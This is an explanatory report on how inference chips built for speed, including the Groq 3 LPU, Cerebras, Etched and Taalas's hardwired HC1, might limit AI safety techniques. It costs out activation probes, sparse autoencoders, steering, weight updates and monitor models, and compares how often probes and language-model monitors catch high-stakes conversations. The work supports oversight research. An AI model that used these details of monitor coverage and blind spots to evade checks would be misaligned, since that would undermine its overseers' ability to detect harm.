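# Could chips built for AI inference shut out safety techniques that need different computation?

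## How does a chip run a language model?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies have generally used the same accelerators, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), both for training models and for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The inference market is now large enough that several firms design chips mainly or only for it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) cites projections that yearly sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over five to eight years. GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

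A specialized chip is cheap to run because its designers left out some of what a general-purpose chip can do. Some AI safety techniques need computation that ordinary text generation does not. Researchers may want to read a model's internal numbers for signs of deception, edit those numbers while the model is generating a sentence, retrain part of the model while it is in use, or replace the usual model design with one that is easier to inspect. Whether inference hardware would interfere with these techniques depends on what a chip has to fetch, compute and store to produce a single word.

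### One token's path through the model

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model whose weights Meta published in 2024, is a convenient example. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has about 8 billion weights, which are numbers the model learned in training and which normally stay fixed during inference. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 16 gigabytes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one.

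A token enters as an index into a table. The chip looks up the matching row and gets a vector of 4,096 numbers, the starting state of what researchers call the residual stream. Each layer then adds to this vector twice, once with the output of an attention block and once with the output of a feed-forward block. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as a plain sum:

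stream after this layer = stream after the previous layer + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the chip multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 128,000 possible next tokens, then converts the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the run again. Every intermediate number in the run is called an activation. The chip computes new activations for each token, using weights that are the same for every user.

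The stream is also the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. Whatever an early layer passes to a late one goes through those 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes per token at 16 bits each. That is small compared with the 16-gigabyte model, and it makes the stream an obvious place to watch or alter the computation.

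Attention is the step in which a token uses information from earlier tokens. The block turns the stream into three kinds of vector: queries, keys and values. It compares the new token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their values. The keys and values of old tokens never change, so the chip stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers in every layer, for a total of about 131 kilobytes. For a model of these dimensions, Patel and Singh give a cache size of 537 megabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the weights, for one of 128,000 tokens.

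The model's 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share keys and values in groups of four, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would be if each head kept its own. Patel and Singh think hardware drove the whole succession of designs for sharing and compressing keys and values, with each design saving memory bandwidth but complicating the architecture. So hardware was already influencing model design on ordinary GPUs.

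The feed-forward block is simpler and works on each token separately. It has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 in each layer, and across all layers these hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights.

### Why decoding waits for memory

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weights account for 16 billion operations per token, and attention adds roughly another billion per token when the text is 4,096 tokens long.

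The chip performs those operations in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can run them through each layer together, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for every token. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. It has to fetch all the weights again for each token.

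The roofline model, a standard tool in performance engineering, shows how much that repeated fetching costs. Its central quantity is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of training slides from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the attainable speed as the smaller of two limits:

operations per second = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

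Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed when intensity is below peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth, because the arithmetic units have to wait for data. Above that ratio, the arithmetic units are the limit.

NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, with 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The chip can therefore perform about 208 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for a single user performs two operations on each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte. For each token, reading 16 gigabytes of weights takes 0.83 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.004 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Even with more multipliers, memory bandwidth would limit this user to 1,200 tokens per second.

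The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is not closing. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, measured in 64-bit operations, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Operators get around the problem by batching: they decode for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models a decoding step as taking whichever is longer, the time to read the weights or the time to do the arithmetic. The cheapest batch is the one where the two are equal:

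best batch size = bytes per weight × peak arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For 16-bit weights on the Rubin GPU, this comes to 208 users. Each still gets a token every 0.83 milliseconds, at 1/208 of the single-user cost. Beyond 208 users, the cost per token stops falling and everyone waits longer for each token.

That formula leaves out the KV cache. Even with batching, the chip must read a separate cache for each user, because each user's text is different. The table gives ideal limits for Llama 3.1 8B on one Rubin GPU, calculated from NVIDIA's specifications and Patel and Singh's cache sizes.

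| Workload | Time to move data | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user, short text | 0.83 ms | 0.004 ms | 1,200 |
| Decode, 208 users, short texts | 0.83 ms | 0.83 ms | 250,000 |
| Decode, 208 users, 4,096 tokens of text each | 6.7 ms | 0.9 ms | 31,000 |
| Prefill, one prompt of 1,000 tokens | 0.83 ms | 4 ms | 250,000 |

With moderately long texts, bandwidth therefore limits decoding again, even in a large batch. At 128,000 tokens per user, memory capacity is also a limit, because only 15 caches of that length fit alongside the weights in the GPU's 288 gigabytes.

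Measurements on real systems show a similar pattern. *SLIM* (2026) profiled Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, and found that at a batch size of 256 memory bandwidth was nearly saturated while the arithmetic units ran well below their peak. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports that beyond a certain batch size, total output barely rises while the delay between tokens grows considerably. For Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It adds that prefill is also becoming more limited by memory as models become sparser, using a smaller share of their weights for each token.

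While a chip is decoding, a safety technique can add a little arithmetic on numbers the chip already holds without slowing it down, because the chip would otherwise spend that time waiting for data from memory. The technique does slow decoding if it adds memory traffic, and in prefill, or with a full batch of short texts, the extra arithmetic adds time too.

### Training, quantization and adapters

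Everything so far is a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works from the last layer to the first and finds how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. At every layer, the chip computes these rates of change, called gradients, for both the weights and the layer's inputs, which is why *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means 32 billion operations per token on top of the 16 billion. Storage may be the harder part for an inference chip. Unlike in plain inference, the chip would have to keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches their layer, store the gradients, and then write new weights.

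Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the bytes a chip must fetch for each weight, and going to 4 bits quarters them. Models lose little accuracy on average. In tests on the Llama 3.1 family, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original accuracy on average, and versions with 4-bit weights kept 99.36%. But Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a quantized model can behave differently across tasks and toolchains. Speed does not always rise in proportion to the bytes saved. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one model on an H200, an older NVIDIA GPU. For a single request, the 8-bit version was only 12% faster, at 387 tokens per second against 346. With 16 requests at once, it produced 2,135 tokens per second against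 1,165. Activations are harder to compress than weights. Patel and Singh explain that in models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few fixed positions in the activation vectors carry values around 100 times larger than usual, so naive 8-bit rounding seriously degrades the model. Anyone who reads or edits activations on a low-precision chip will have to account for those outliers.

A LoRA adapter changes a model's behaviour without rewriting its weights. The method, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the resulting computation, for an input x:

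output = Wx + BAx

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it whose thin side is 16 numbers wide has 131,072. On GPT-3, a much larger model, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. After training, an operator can add the product BA into W, and the adapter then adds no computation at inference. Keeping the adapter separate takes some extra arithmetic and memory traffic, but it would work even on a chip whose main weights cannot change, provided the chip has memory for A and B and a way to add their output to W's.

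### What a specialized chip saves

Most of the saving comes from moving less data. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip uses only a few. The memory is also expensive. Ma and Patterson show that the price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025. A designer can reduce the traffic by keeping weights in SRAM, the small and much faster memory on the chip, or eliminate it by building the weights into the circuits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a chip with built-in weights in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, arguing that repeatedly fetching weights consumes most of the power in current systems.

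Designers can also cut control logic. A GPU has to run almost any program, so it uses area and energy to decode instructions, schedule work and predict which data to keep in nearby memory. If the sequence of operations is fixed in advance, the chip can omit much of this logic, though it is unclear how much money this saves by itself.

A chip can also be made simpler by supporting fewer number formats. NVIDIA's specification for the Rubin GPU covers formats from 4 to 64 bits, but a chip that will only run 4-bit models can do without the wider ones. Fixing the weights makes the arithmetic circuits smaller still, because a circuit that multiplies by one constant is simpler than one that multiplies by any number. Liu and colleagues put a constant 4-bit multiplier at about a sixth of the size of a general one.

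Each of these savings depends on an assumption about what the chip will never have to do, and designers may make that assumption without thinking about safety. Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory to hold model weights, with 512 gigabytes per stack compared with 48 for a current HBM stack. Flash wears out with repeated writing, which they consider acceptable because weights do not change during inference. Such a system would be poorly suited to updating the weights continually, even though nobody had set out to prevent that.

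### Five operations and three grades of foreclosure

The question is whether chips optimized for forward passes through one kind of model, or perhaps one particular model, would shut out safety techniques that need different computation. The techniques discussed here need five operations.

| Operation | What the chip must allow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations | Copying or processing intermediate numbers as the model runs | A probe, a small classifier that flags suspicious internal states |
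| Write activations | Altering those numbers before the next layer uses them | Steering, such as adding a vector to the residual stream to suppress a behaviour |
| Change weights | Overwriting weights or attaching an adapter, and for learning on the spot, a backward pass | Fixing a flaw found after release; test-time training, which updates some weights during use |
| Run a different architecture | Executing layers that the chip's designers did not plan for | A recurrent model, which carries a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache |
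| Run a second model | Holding another set of weights, or passing data to a chip that does | A monitor model that checks the first model's output |

These operations are also useful outside safety work. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong et al., 2026) lists speculative decoding among the uses of internal states. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens ahead of the large one, and the drafts improve if the small model can use the large model's activations. Chip buyers therefore have a commercial reason to want at least some access to those activations.

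Yu and colleagues also describe a software limit. Popular serving software fuses the steps of attention into one fast routine, so an outside tool cannot read the attention scores unless someone modifies that routine. The GPU itself could expose the scores, so a programmer can remove this limit by changing the code. No code change can add a circuit that a chip was built without.

A chip can shut out a safety technique by making it impossible, impractical or delayed. A technique is impossible if no software or budget would make the chip perform it, as with editing a weight that exists only as a pattern of metal wires. It is impractical if the chip can perform it, but so slowly or with so much extra energy or hardware that a company serving millions of users would decline to use it. It is delayed if the company has to wait for a new or revised chip, and the harm depends on how many months that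 takes and what happens in the meantime.

How severely a chip restricts a safety technique can depend on whether we assess the chip or the company that owns it. Editing weights is impossible on a hardwired chip, but the company may face only a delay if a revised version is on order, or an expense if it can move its users to GPUs.

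## How specialized are today's inference chips, and what do they give up?

Chips for AI inference differ most in what their owners can change after manufacture. The owner of a GPU can replace the weights, the program and the model architecture. The HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas, has a language model built into it. Its owner can attach a small adapter and adjust the context length but cannot load a different model. Most chips that companies were buying in late 2026 lie between these two.

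### Chips that can also train

A GPU keeps weights, activations and programs in rewritable memory, so a programmer can load a new model, invent a new kind of layer, run a backward pass or copy out an intermediate value, all without new hardware. NVIDIA still describes its Rubin GPUs as general-purpose machines for training and inference, although it now sells a separate product for the fastest decoding. Some properties are fixed when the chip is made, including the number formats it handles natively and the ratio of its arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth.

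Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are a little more specialized. A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours in lockstep. The grid handles large matrix multiplications very efficiently but irregular work poorly. The weights are still stored in ordinary memory, and *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) counts TPUs among the chips that remain fully programmable. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic has trained Claude models on Trainium, so both chips routinely run backward passes. Microsoft's Maia 200 is similar, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a general-purpose accelerator for various AI models.

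### Groq 3 and Cerebras: weights in SRAM

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit) trades memory capacity for speed. NVIDIA licensed the technology from the startup Groq in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). NVIDIA says the rack built around the chip, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production by August 2026. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of on-chip SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second. That is nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, with less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. Llama 3.1 8B, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would fill the memory of 32 of the rack's 256 chips.

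The LPU has separate units for matrix multiplication, for arithmetic on individual numbers and for rearranging data. Before a run starts, a compiler decides what each unit will do on each clock cycle and when each piece of data will move between chips. An owner can therefore load new weights and compile new programs. But the schedule leaves little room for decisions during a run, so an operator who wants to copy activations to a monitor would probably have to include the copying when compiling the program.

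NVIDIA presents the LPX only as an inference accelerator. A backward pass is also mostly matrix multiplication, so the LPU's arithmetic units do not obviously rule it out. Memory is the tighter limit. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per weight, including the gradients and the running averages the training algorithm keeps. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 128 gigabytes, which would fill all the SRAM in a rack and leave no room for activations. The rack also has DRAM, but it is slower, and using it would give up the speed that justifies buying the chip.

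NVIDIA pairs these racks with racks of Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA describes three ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Groq chips | What crosses between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode apart | Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn of the conversation |
| Attention and feed-forward apart | Prefill and attention | Feed-forward blocks | Activations for each token, once per full-attention layer |
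| Speculative decoding | The large model | A small model that drafts tokens | Draft tokens and corrections |

Activations pass between the GPUs and the Groq LPUs layer by layer only when attention and feed-forward blocks run on different racks. NVIDIA's product page omits this condition and describes the GPUs and LPUs as jointly computing every layer for every output token. In models where some layers attend only to recent tokens, the LPUs may be able to run those layers alone, so the exchange may be needed only for the full-attention layers.

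All 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B use full attention. If one vector of 4,096 numbers crossed between machines in each direction at every layer, the traffic would be about half a megabyte per token. These vectors are close to what a safety monitor would read, and NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, controls their transfer. NVIDIA does not say in its descriptions whether a customer can copy them on the way.

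Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, confirmed the speed on a medium-sized model, Gemma 4 31B, using a system in one of NVIDIA's own data centres. It measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000-token prompts and 3,382 with 10,000-token prompts, so longer prompts did not slow the output. NVIDIA's claim of up to 35 times the output per megawatt of its earlier GB200 racks applies to a two-trillion-weight model producing 400 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA recommends GPUs for bulk work, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

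Cerebras also keeps weights in SRAM, but makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Liu and colleagues list the current version, the WSE-3, as measuring 46,225 square millimetres and generating 2,940 tokens per second with GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Cerebras now sells fast inference, but its hardware can also train models. In 2023 the company used the previous generation to train a family of models called Cerebras-GPT. The chip's specialization is therefore partly marketing, and an owner gives up memory capacity and familiar software more than the ability to run a particular kind of computation.

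### Etched's low-voltage racks

The startup Etched launched in 2021 to build chips for specific models and later switched to accelerators for a variety of architectures (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). The hardware it now ships is therefore less specialized than the company's name suggests.

One of the two main ideas in Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) is to run the chip's math blocks, the circuits that multiply and add, at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter. Heat limits how much arithmetic a chip can sustain, so a cooler chip can do more. Etched says that other chips often sustain under half of their peak arithmetic speed because they slow down to avoid overheating, while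 its own run large sparse models at over 80% of peak. Circuits also switch more slowly at low voltage, and Etched has not disclosed how its math blocks overcome this.

The other idea is a memory pool shared by all the chips in a cluster. Each chip combines HBM for capacity with SRAM for speed, and a fast network lets chips read from one another's memory with little delay. Deutscher repeats a *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which the network finishes some tasks in 700 milliseconds, compared with 4,000 for rival chips. The ratio may be right, but the unit is surely wrong, because a system that needed 0.7 seconds for one exchange between chips would be too slow for conversation.

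Etched's first customer was Jane Street, a trading and investment firm, which installed a rack in its data centre in July 2026. Jane Street then led the $700 million funding round that Etched announced in August, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a non-investor would be. Etched reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts and says that early customer tests show leading speed and efficiency, but it gives no token rates.

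An owner can presumably load new weights, as on a GPU, because HBM and SRAM are both rewritable. It is much less clear how freely an owner can program the math blocks. Etched's account covers prefill, decode and power delivery in some detail but leaves out training, number formats and access to activations.

### Taalas's HC1: a model in the silicon

Among companies with a working product, Taalas has specialized furthest. Its HC1 chip runs only Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the chip is mask ROM, a kind of memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern it prints on the chip. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor stores a four-bit weight and does the multiplication for it, but the company is keeping the method secret.

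TSMC makes the HC1 on a 6-nanometre process. The chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that current equipment can print in one piece. A card with one chip uses about 200 watts, and a server with ten cards uses 2,500. The design uses no HBM because the weights never move.

The KV cache and any LoRA adapters, the parts of the computation that do change, sit in SRAM on the same chip. Bajic writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that customers can fine-tune the model through adapters and configure the size of its context window. Taalas has not published the amount of SRAM, but it cannot be large. At 16 bits, Llama's cache for about 4,000 tokens of text would not fit in the entire SRAM of a Groq 3 LPU. Adapters use the same space. An adapter 16 numbers wide on every large matrix in the model has about 42 million weights, which at 16 bits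 take up as much memory as the cache for 640 tokens.

Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. heise online got almost 16,000 in the public demonstration. For the same model, it lists around 230 on an NVIDIA H200 and 1,936 on Cerebras. Bajic also claims that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. The speed comparisons somewhat favor the HC1 because they are for a single user, which leaves out the throughput a GPU gains from batching. Bajic gives no total speed for the HC1 with many users.

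Taalas also stored the model's weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that the model loses some quality compared with running on a GPU. The company's next platform, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format.

Replacing the model means making new chips. A chip has layers of metal wiring above a layer of transistors, and a factory prints each layer's pattern through a photomask. SiliconANGLE reports that Taalas changes only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers for a new model, and The Next Platform reports that both are metal. The rest of the design carries over, which saves most of the engineering and masks. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as having Taalas put it on chips in reasonable volumes.

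Taalas says all this takes two months, but reports differ on what that includes. The Next Platform says customers go from finished weights to working cards in that time. SiliconANGLE calls it the tape-out time, which normally means the time until a finished design goes to the factory for manufacturing. Either way, cards already in data centres will keep running the old model until someone replaces them.

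Larger models will need many chips. Kharya expects the next generation to hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, so a model the size of DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would need about 34 chips. Taalas plans to split a model into consecutive parts, put each on its own card, and connect the cards through PCI Express, the standard expansion bus in servers. The activations for each token would then cross that bus about 33 times, and software on the server might be able to read them there. Neither Bajic nor The Next Platform says whether customers will have that access or whether they can read any activations inside the HC1 itself, and neither discusses training.

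Taalas no longer has to finance its hardwired chips alone, because AMD has bought the company. AMD announced the deal on August 6 (AMD, 2026) and completed it on November 17 for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that it will pay only if certain conditions hold (박, 2026). AMD intends to add Taalas's technology to its accelerator roadmap and to build systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. In such a system, the GPUs could do some of the work that a hardwired chip cannot, though AMD has not described how the two would share it.

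### Three research designs

Academic groups have worked out other ways to fix weights in hardware, and they publish more detail than Taalas does. Their performance figures come mainly from models and simulations of chips that nobody has yet manufactured.

The most ambitious is the Hardwired-Neurons LPU of Liu and colleagues, a set of 16 chips with the weights of GPT-oss 120B in their wiring. The design exploits the fact that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. For each output of a matrix multiplication, the chip has a region for each value. A wire carries every input to the region that matches its weight, the region adds up the inputs it receives, and a circuit multiplies the sum by the region's value:

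a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Adding the 16 results gives the output. Changing a weight means moving a wire. The routing also works in only one direction. A backward pass has to multiply by the same matrices with inputs and outputs exchanged, and the design has no circuit for that.

Liu and colleagues put all of these wires in a few upper metal layers, so the 16 chips can share 60 of the 70 photomasks, including the most expensive ones. They estimate that the first version would cost $184 million and each later set of weights $44.3 million. Fixing the weights in the transistors instead would cost at least $6 billion in masks. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, they estimate that the first version would cost $38 million. That looks plausible next to the $30 million that Taalas says it spent getting to the HC1, although Taalas used an older and cheaper manufacturing process.

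The performance claims need more caution. Liu and colleagues predict that their design will produce 249,960 tokens per second and 36 tokens per joule, which are 5,555 and 1,047 times what they measured on an NVIDIA H100. But they recorded only 45 tokens per second on the H100, while their design works on up to 216 texts at once. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion of its weights for each token, or roughly 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so its bandwidth would in principle allow more than 1,000 tokens per second even for one user. Liu and colleagues also claim 8.57 times as much output per dollar as H100s over three years, with new weights every year. An H100 producing about 390 tokens per second across all its users would eliminate that advantage.

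The design keeps some flexible parts. A separate unit on each chip handles attention and adds each block's output to the residual stream, and an on-chip buffer holds some activations. Liu and colleagues do not describe a way for outside software to access them. They leave LoRA adapters to future work, along with programmable rules for choosing the next token.

Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture is a much smaller device, for running models on personal computers. It builds the weights into logic circuits and has no memory. An ordinary processor, the host, stores the KV cache and computes attention. At every layer, the device sends keys and values to the host and receives the attention output. Software on the host therefore handles some of the model's internal numbers 32 times per token, which is unusual access for a hardwired design. Li puts the total traffic at 832 kilobytes per token, but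 that leaves out the queries, which the host would also need.

Li calculates that the device uses one-fiftieth as much energy per operation as a GPU, and that the whole system, including its host, is 10 to 15 times as efficient. The fiftyfold figure assumes that the GPU fetches every weight again for each operation. If 208 users shared each fetch, as in the best batch for the Rubin GPU, the device's advantage would fall to about tenfold, based on Li's other numbers. The system generates only 10 to 20 tokens per second because it relies on a laptop processor, which is slow at attention.

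In tests on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, hardwiring a single artificial neuron reduced the logic it needed by a factor of 1.81. But a small hardwired network needed 15 times as much logic as the conventional version and did not fit on the test chip.

Changing the weights requires making a new device. Li estimates $2 million to $3 million for a set of masks on an old 28-nanometre process, and about $190 per device for a 7-billion-weight model if a manufacturer makes 100,000 devices. Li accepts that this rules out continual learning and personalization, and suggests a compromise that hardwires the feed-forward blocks but keeps the matrices that produce queries, keys and values in SRAM. An owner could then retrain part of the model, and Li expects the design to retain 70–80% of the energy advantage.

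*CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids permanent weights. Its design stores the main weights in resistive memory, which holds each number as the electrical resistance of a tiny cell and multiplies in place. An owner can rewrite the cells, but only a limited number of times, and each write takes a lot of energy. LoRA adapters go in nearby SRAM, which is quick to rewrite. A programmable network between the memory blocks does the arithmetic on activations, including attention. In simulation on Mistral 7B, the design had up to 2.38 times the throughput of an H100 and 27 times its energy efficiency. These gains are smaller than those Liu and colleagues claim, but loading a new model would not require a new chip.

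In the table below, "not stated" means the cited descriptions of a chip don't settle the point, and "likely" marks an inference from the chip's design.

| Design | Writable weights | Programmable operations | Backward pass | Access to intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes after changes to the serving software |
| TPU, Trainium | Yes | Yes; best at large matrix multiplications | Yes | Likely |
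| Groq 3 LPU | Yes | Yes, on a schedule set before the run | Not stated; sold for inference | Activations leave the chip in one arrangement; customer access not stated |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Etched | Likely | Several architectures; details not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Taalas HC1 | Adapters only | Context length; otherwise not stated | Not stated; cannot update the main weights | Not stated |
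| Hardwired-Neurons LPU | No; adapters are future work | No; some are future work | No | Activations in an on-chip buffer; outside access not stated |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | No | Only on the host | No | Yes, for keys, values and attention outputs |
| CHIPSMORE | Yes, but the main weights tolerate few rewrites | Yes, in the network between memory blocks | Unlikely for the main weights, because of wear | Likely, through the programmable network |

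## Does specialized hardware make it costlier to monitor activations?

A probe turns a model's activations into a score, such as the probability that a user wants help with a biological weapon. The simplest kind is linear. For each token, it multiplies every number in the residual stream by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

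score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b)

Running a linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 operations per token. The forward pass takes 16 billion, so the probe adds about one part in two million.

A linear probe can also read all 32 layers. The chip does not have to gather the 32 vectors in one place, because each layer contributes a single number to the total, and the chip can add these up as the token passes through. The probe's computation rises to 262,144 operations per token, or one part in 61,000 of the model's own. At 16 bits, the probe's weights take up 262 kilobytes, the same as the KV cache for two tokens.

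Copying the activations off the chip is harder. The 32 layers produce 262 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes per second at the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second. A 16-lane PCI Express 5.0 slot is fast enough, since it carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, but storing a day of activations from one busy chip would take 385 terabytes. In prefill, a Rubin GPU running the same model at its ideal 250,000 tokens per second would produce about 66 gigabytes per second, slightly more than the slot can carry. A chip that computes the score itself needs to send only a few bytes per token.

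### Heavier detectors

An attention probe multiplies each token's activation vector by two learned vectors, where a linear probe uses one. One product scores the token, and the other determines how much that score counts. The chip can keep running totals as the text grows, so the computation required stays close to that of a linear probe.

A sparse autoencoder is much larger than a linear probe. It describes an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable concept. To find the active features, the chip multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per feature. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an autoencoder with 32,768 features has 134 million weights in that matrix and takes 268 million operations per token, about a sixtieth of the forward pass. At 16 bits, the matrix would fill more than half the SRAM of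 a Groq 3 LPU. If an operator cares about only a few features, the chip can often compute just those rows, each of which takes as much computation as a linear probe. The chip can also send the layer's activations to a GPU that runs the autoencoder. For an HC1 at full speed, this would take 139 megabytes per second of traffic and about 0.1% of a Rubin GPU's peak arithmetic.

Other detectors read the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. These are far larger than the residual stream. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, with 4,096 tokens of text, each new token produces 4,096 attention weights per head, or 8.4 megabytes in total at 16 bits per weight.

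| Detector on Llama 3.1 8B | Operations per token | Share of the forward pass | Data to copy per token if the detector runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 1 in 2 million | 8 kB |
| Attention probe with one head, one layer | About 16,000 | 1 in 1 million | 8 kB |
| Linear probe, all layers | 262,144 | 1 in 61,000 | 262 kB |
| Sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, one layer | 268 million | 1 in 60 | 8 kB |
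| Detector reading all attention patterns, 4,096 tokens of text | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector | 8.4 MB |

### How well do cheap probes work?

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on activations from one of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the tests used six other datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights, using about a millionth of the computation. But when false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

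*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which a linear probe with 5,377 parameters did better than three commercial language models used as monitors on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend a cascade because probes and language models make different mistakes. A probe checks every case and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. For the same amount of computation, this can beat either method alone.

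Anthropic has developed a similar arrangement. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They note that a separate safety classifier can add about 25% to the cost of running a model. Their linear probes did about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the main model, at almost no extra cost. A short dangerous passage in a long prompt could have little effect on a probe's average score, so one version kept a moving average and used its highest value. To do that, a chip would need to store only the current average and the highest one so far.

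They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It matched a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size and added only one layer of computation. This suits a GPU better than a hardwired chip, which would need writable memory for the retrained copy. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 218 million weights, which would take up 436 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

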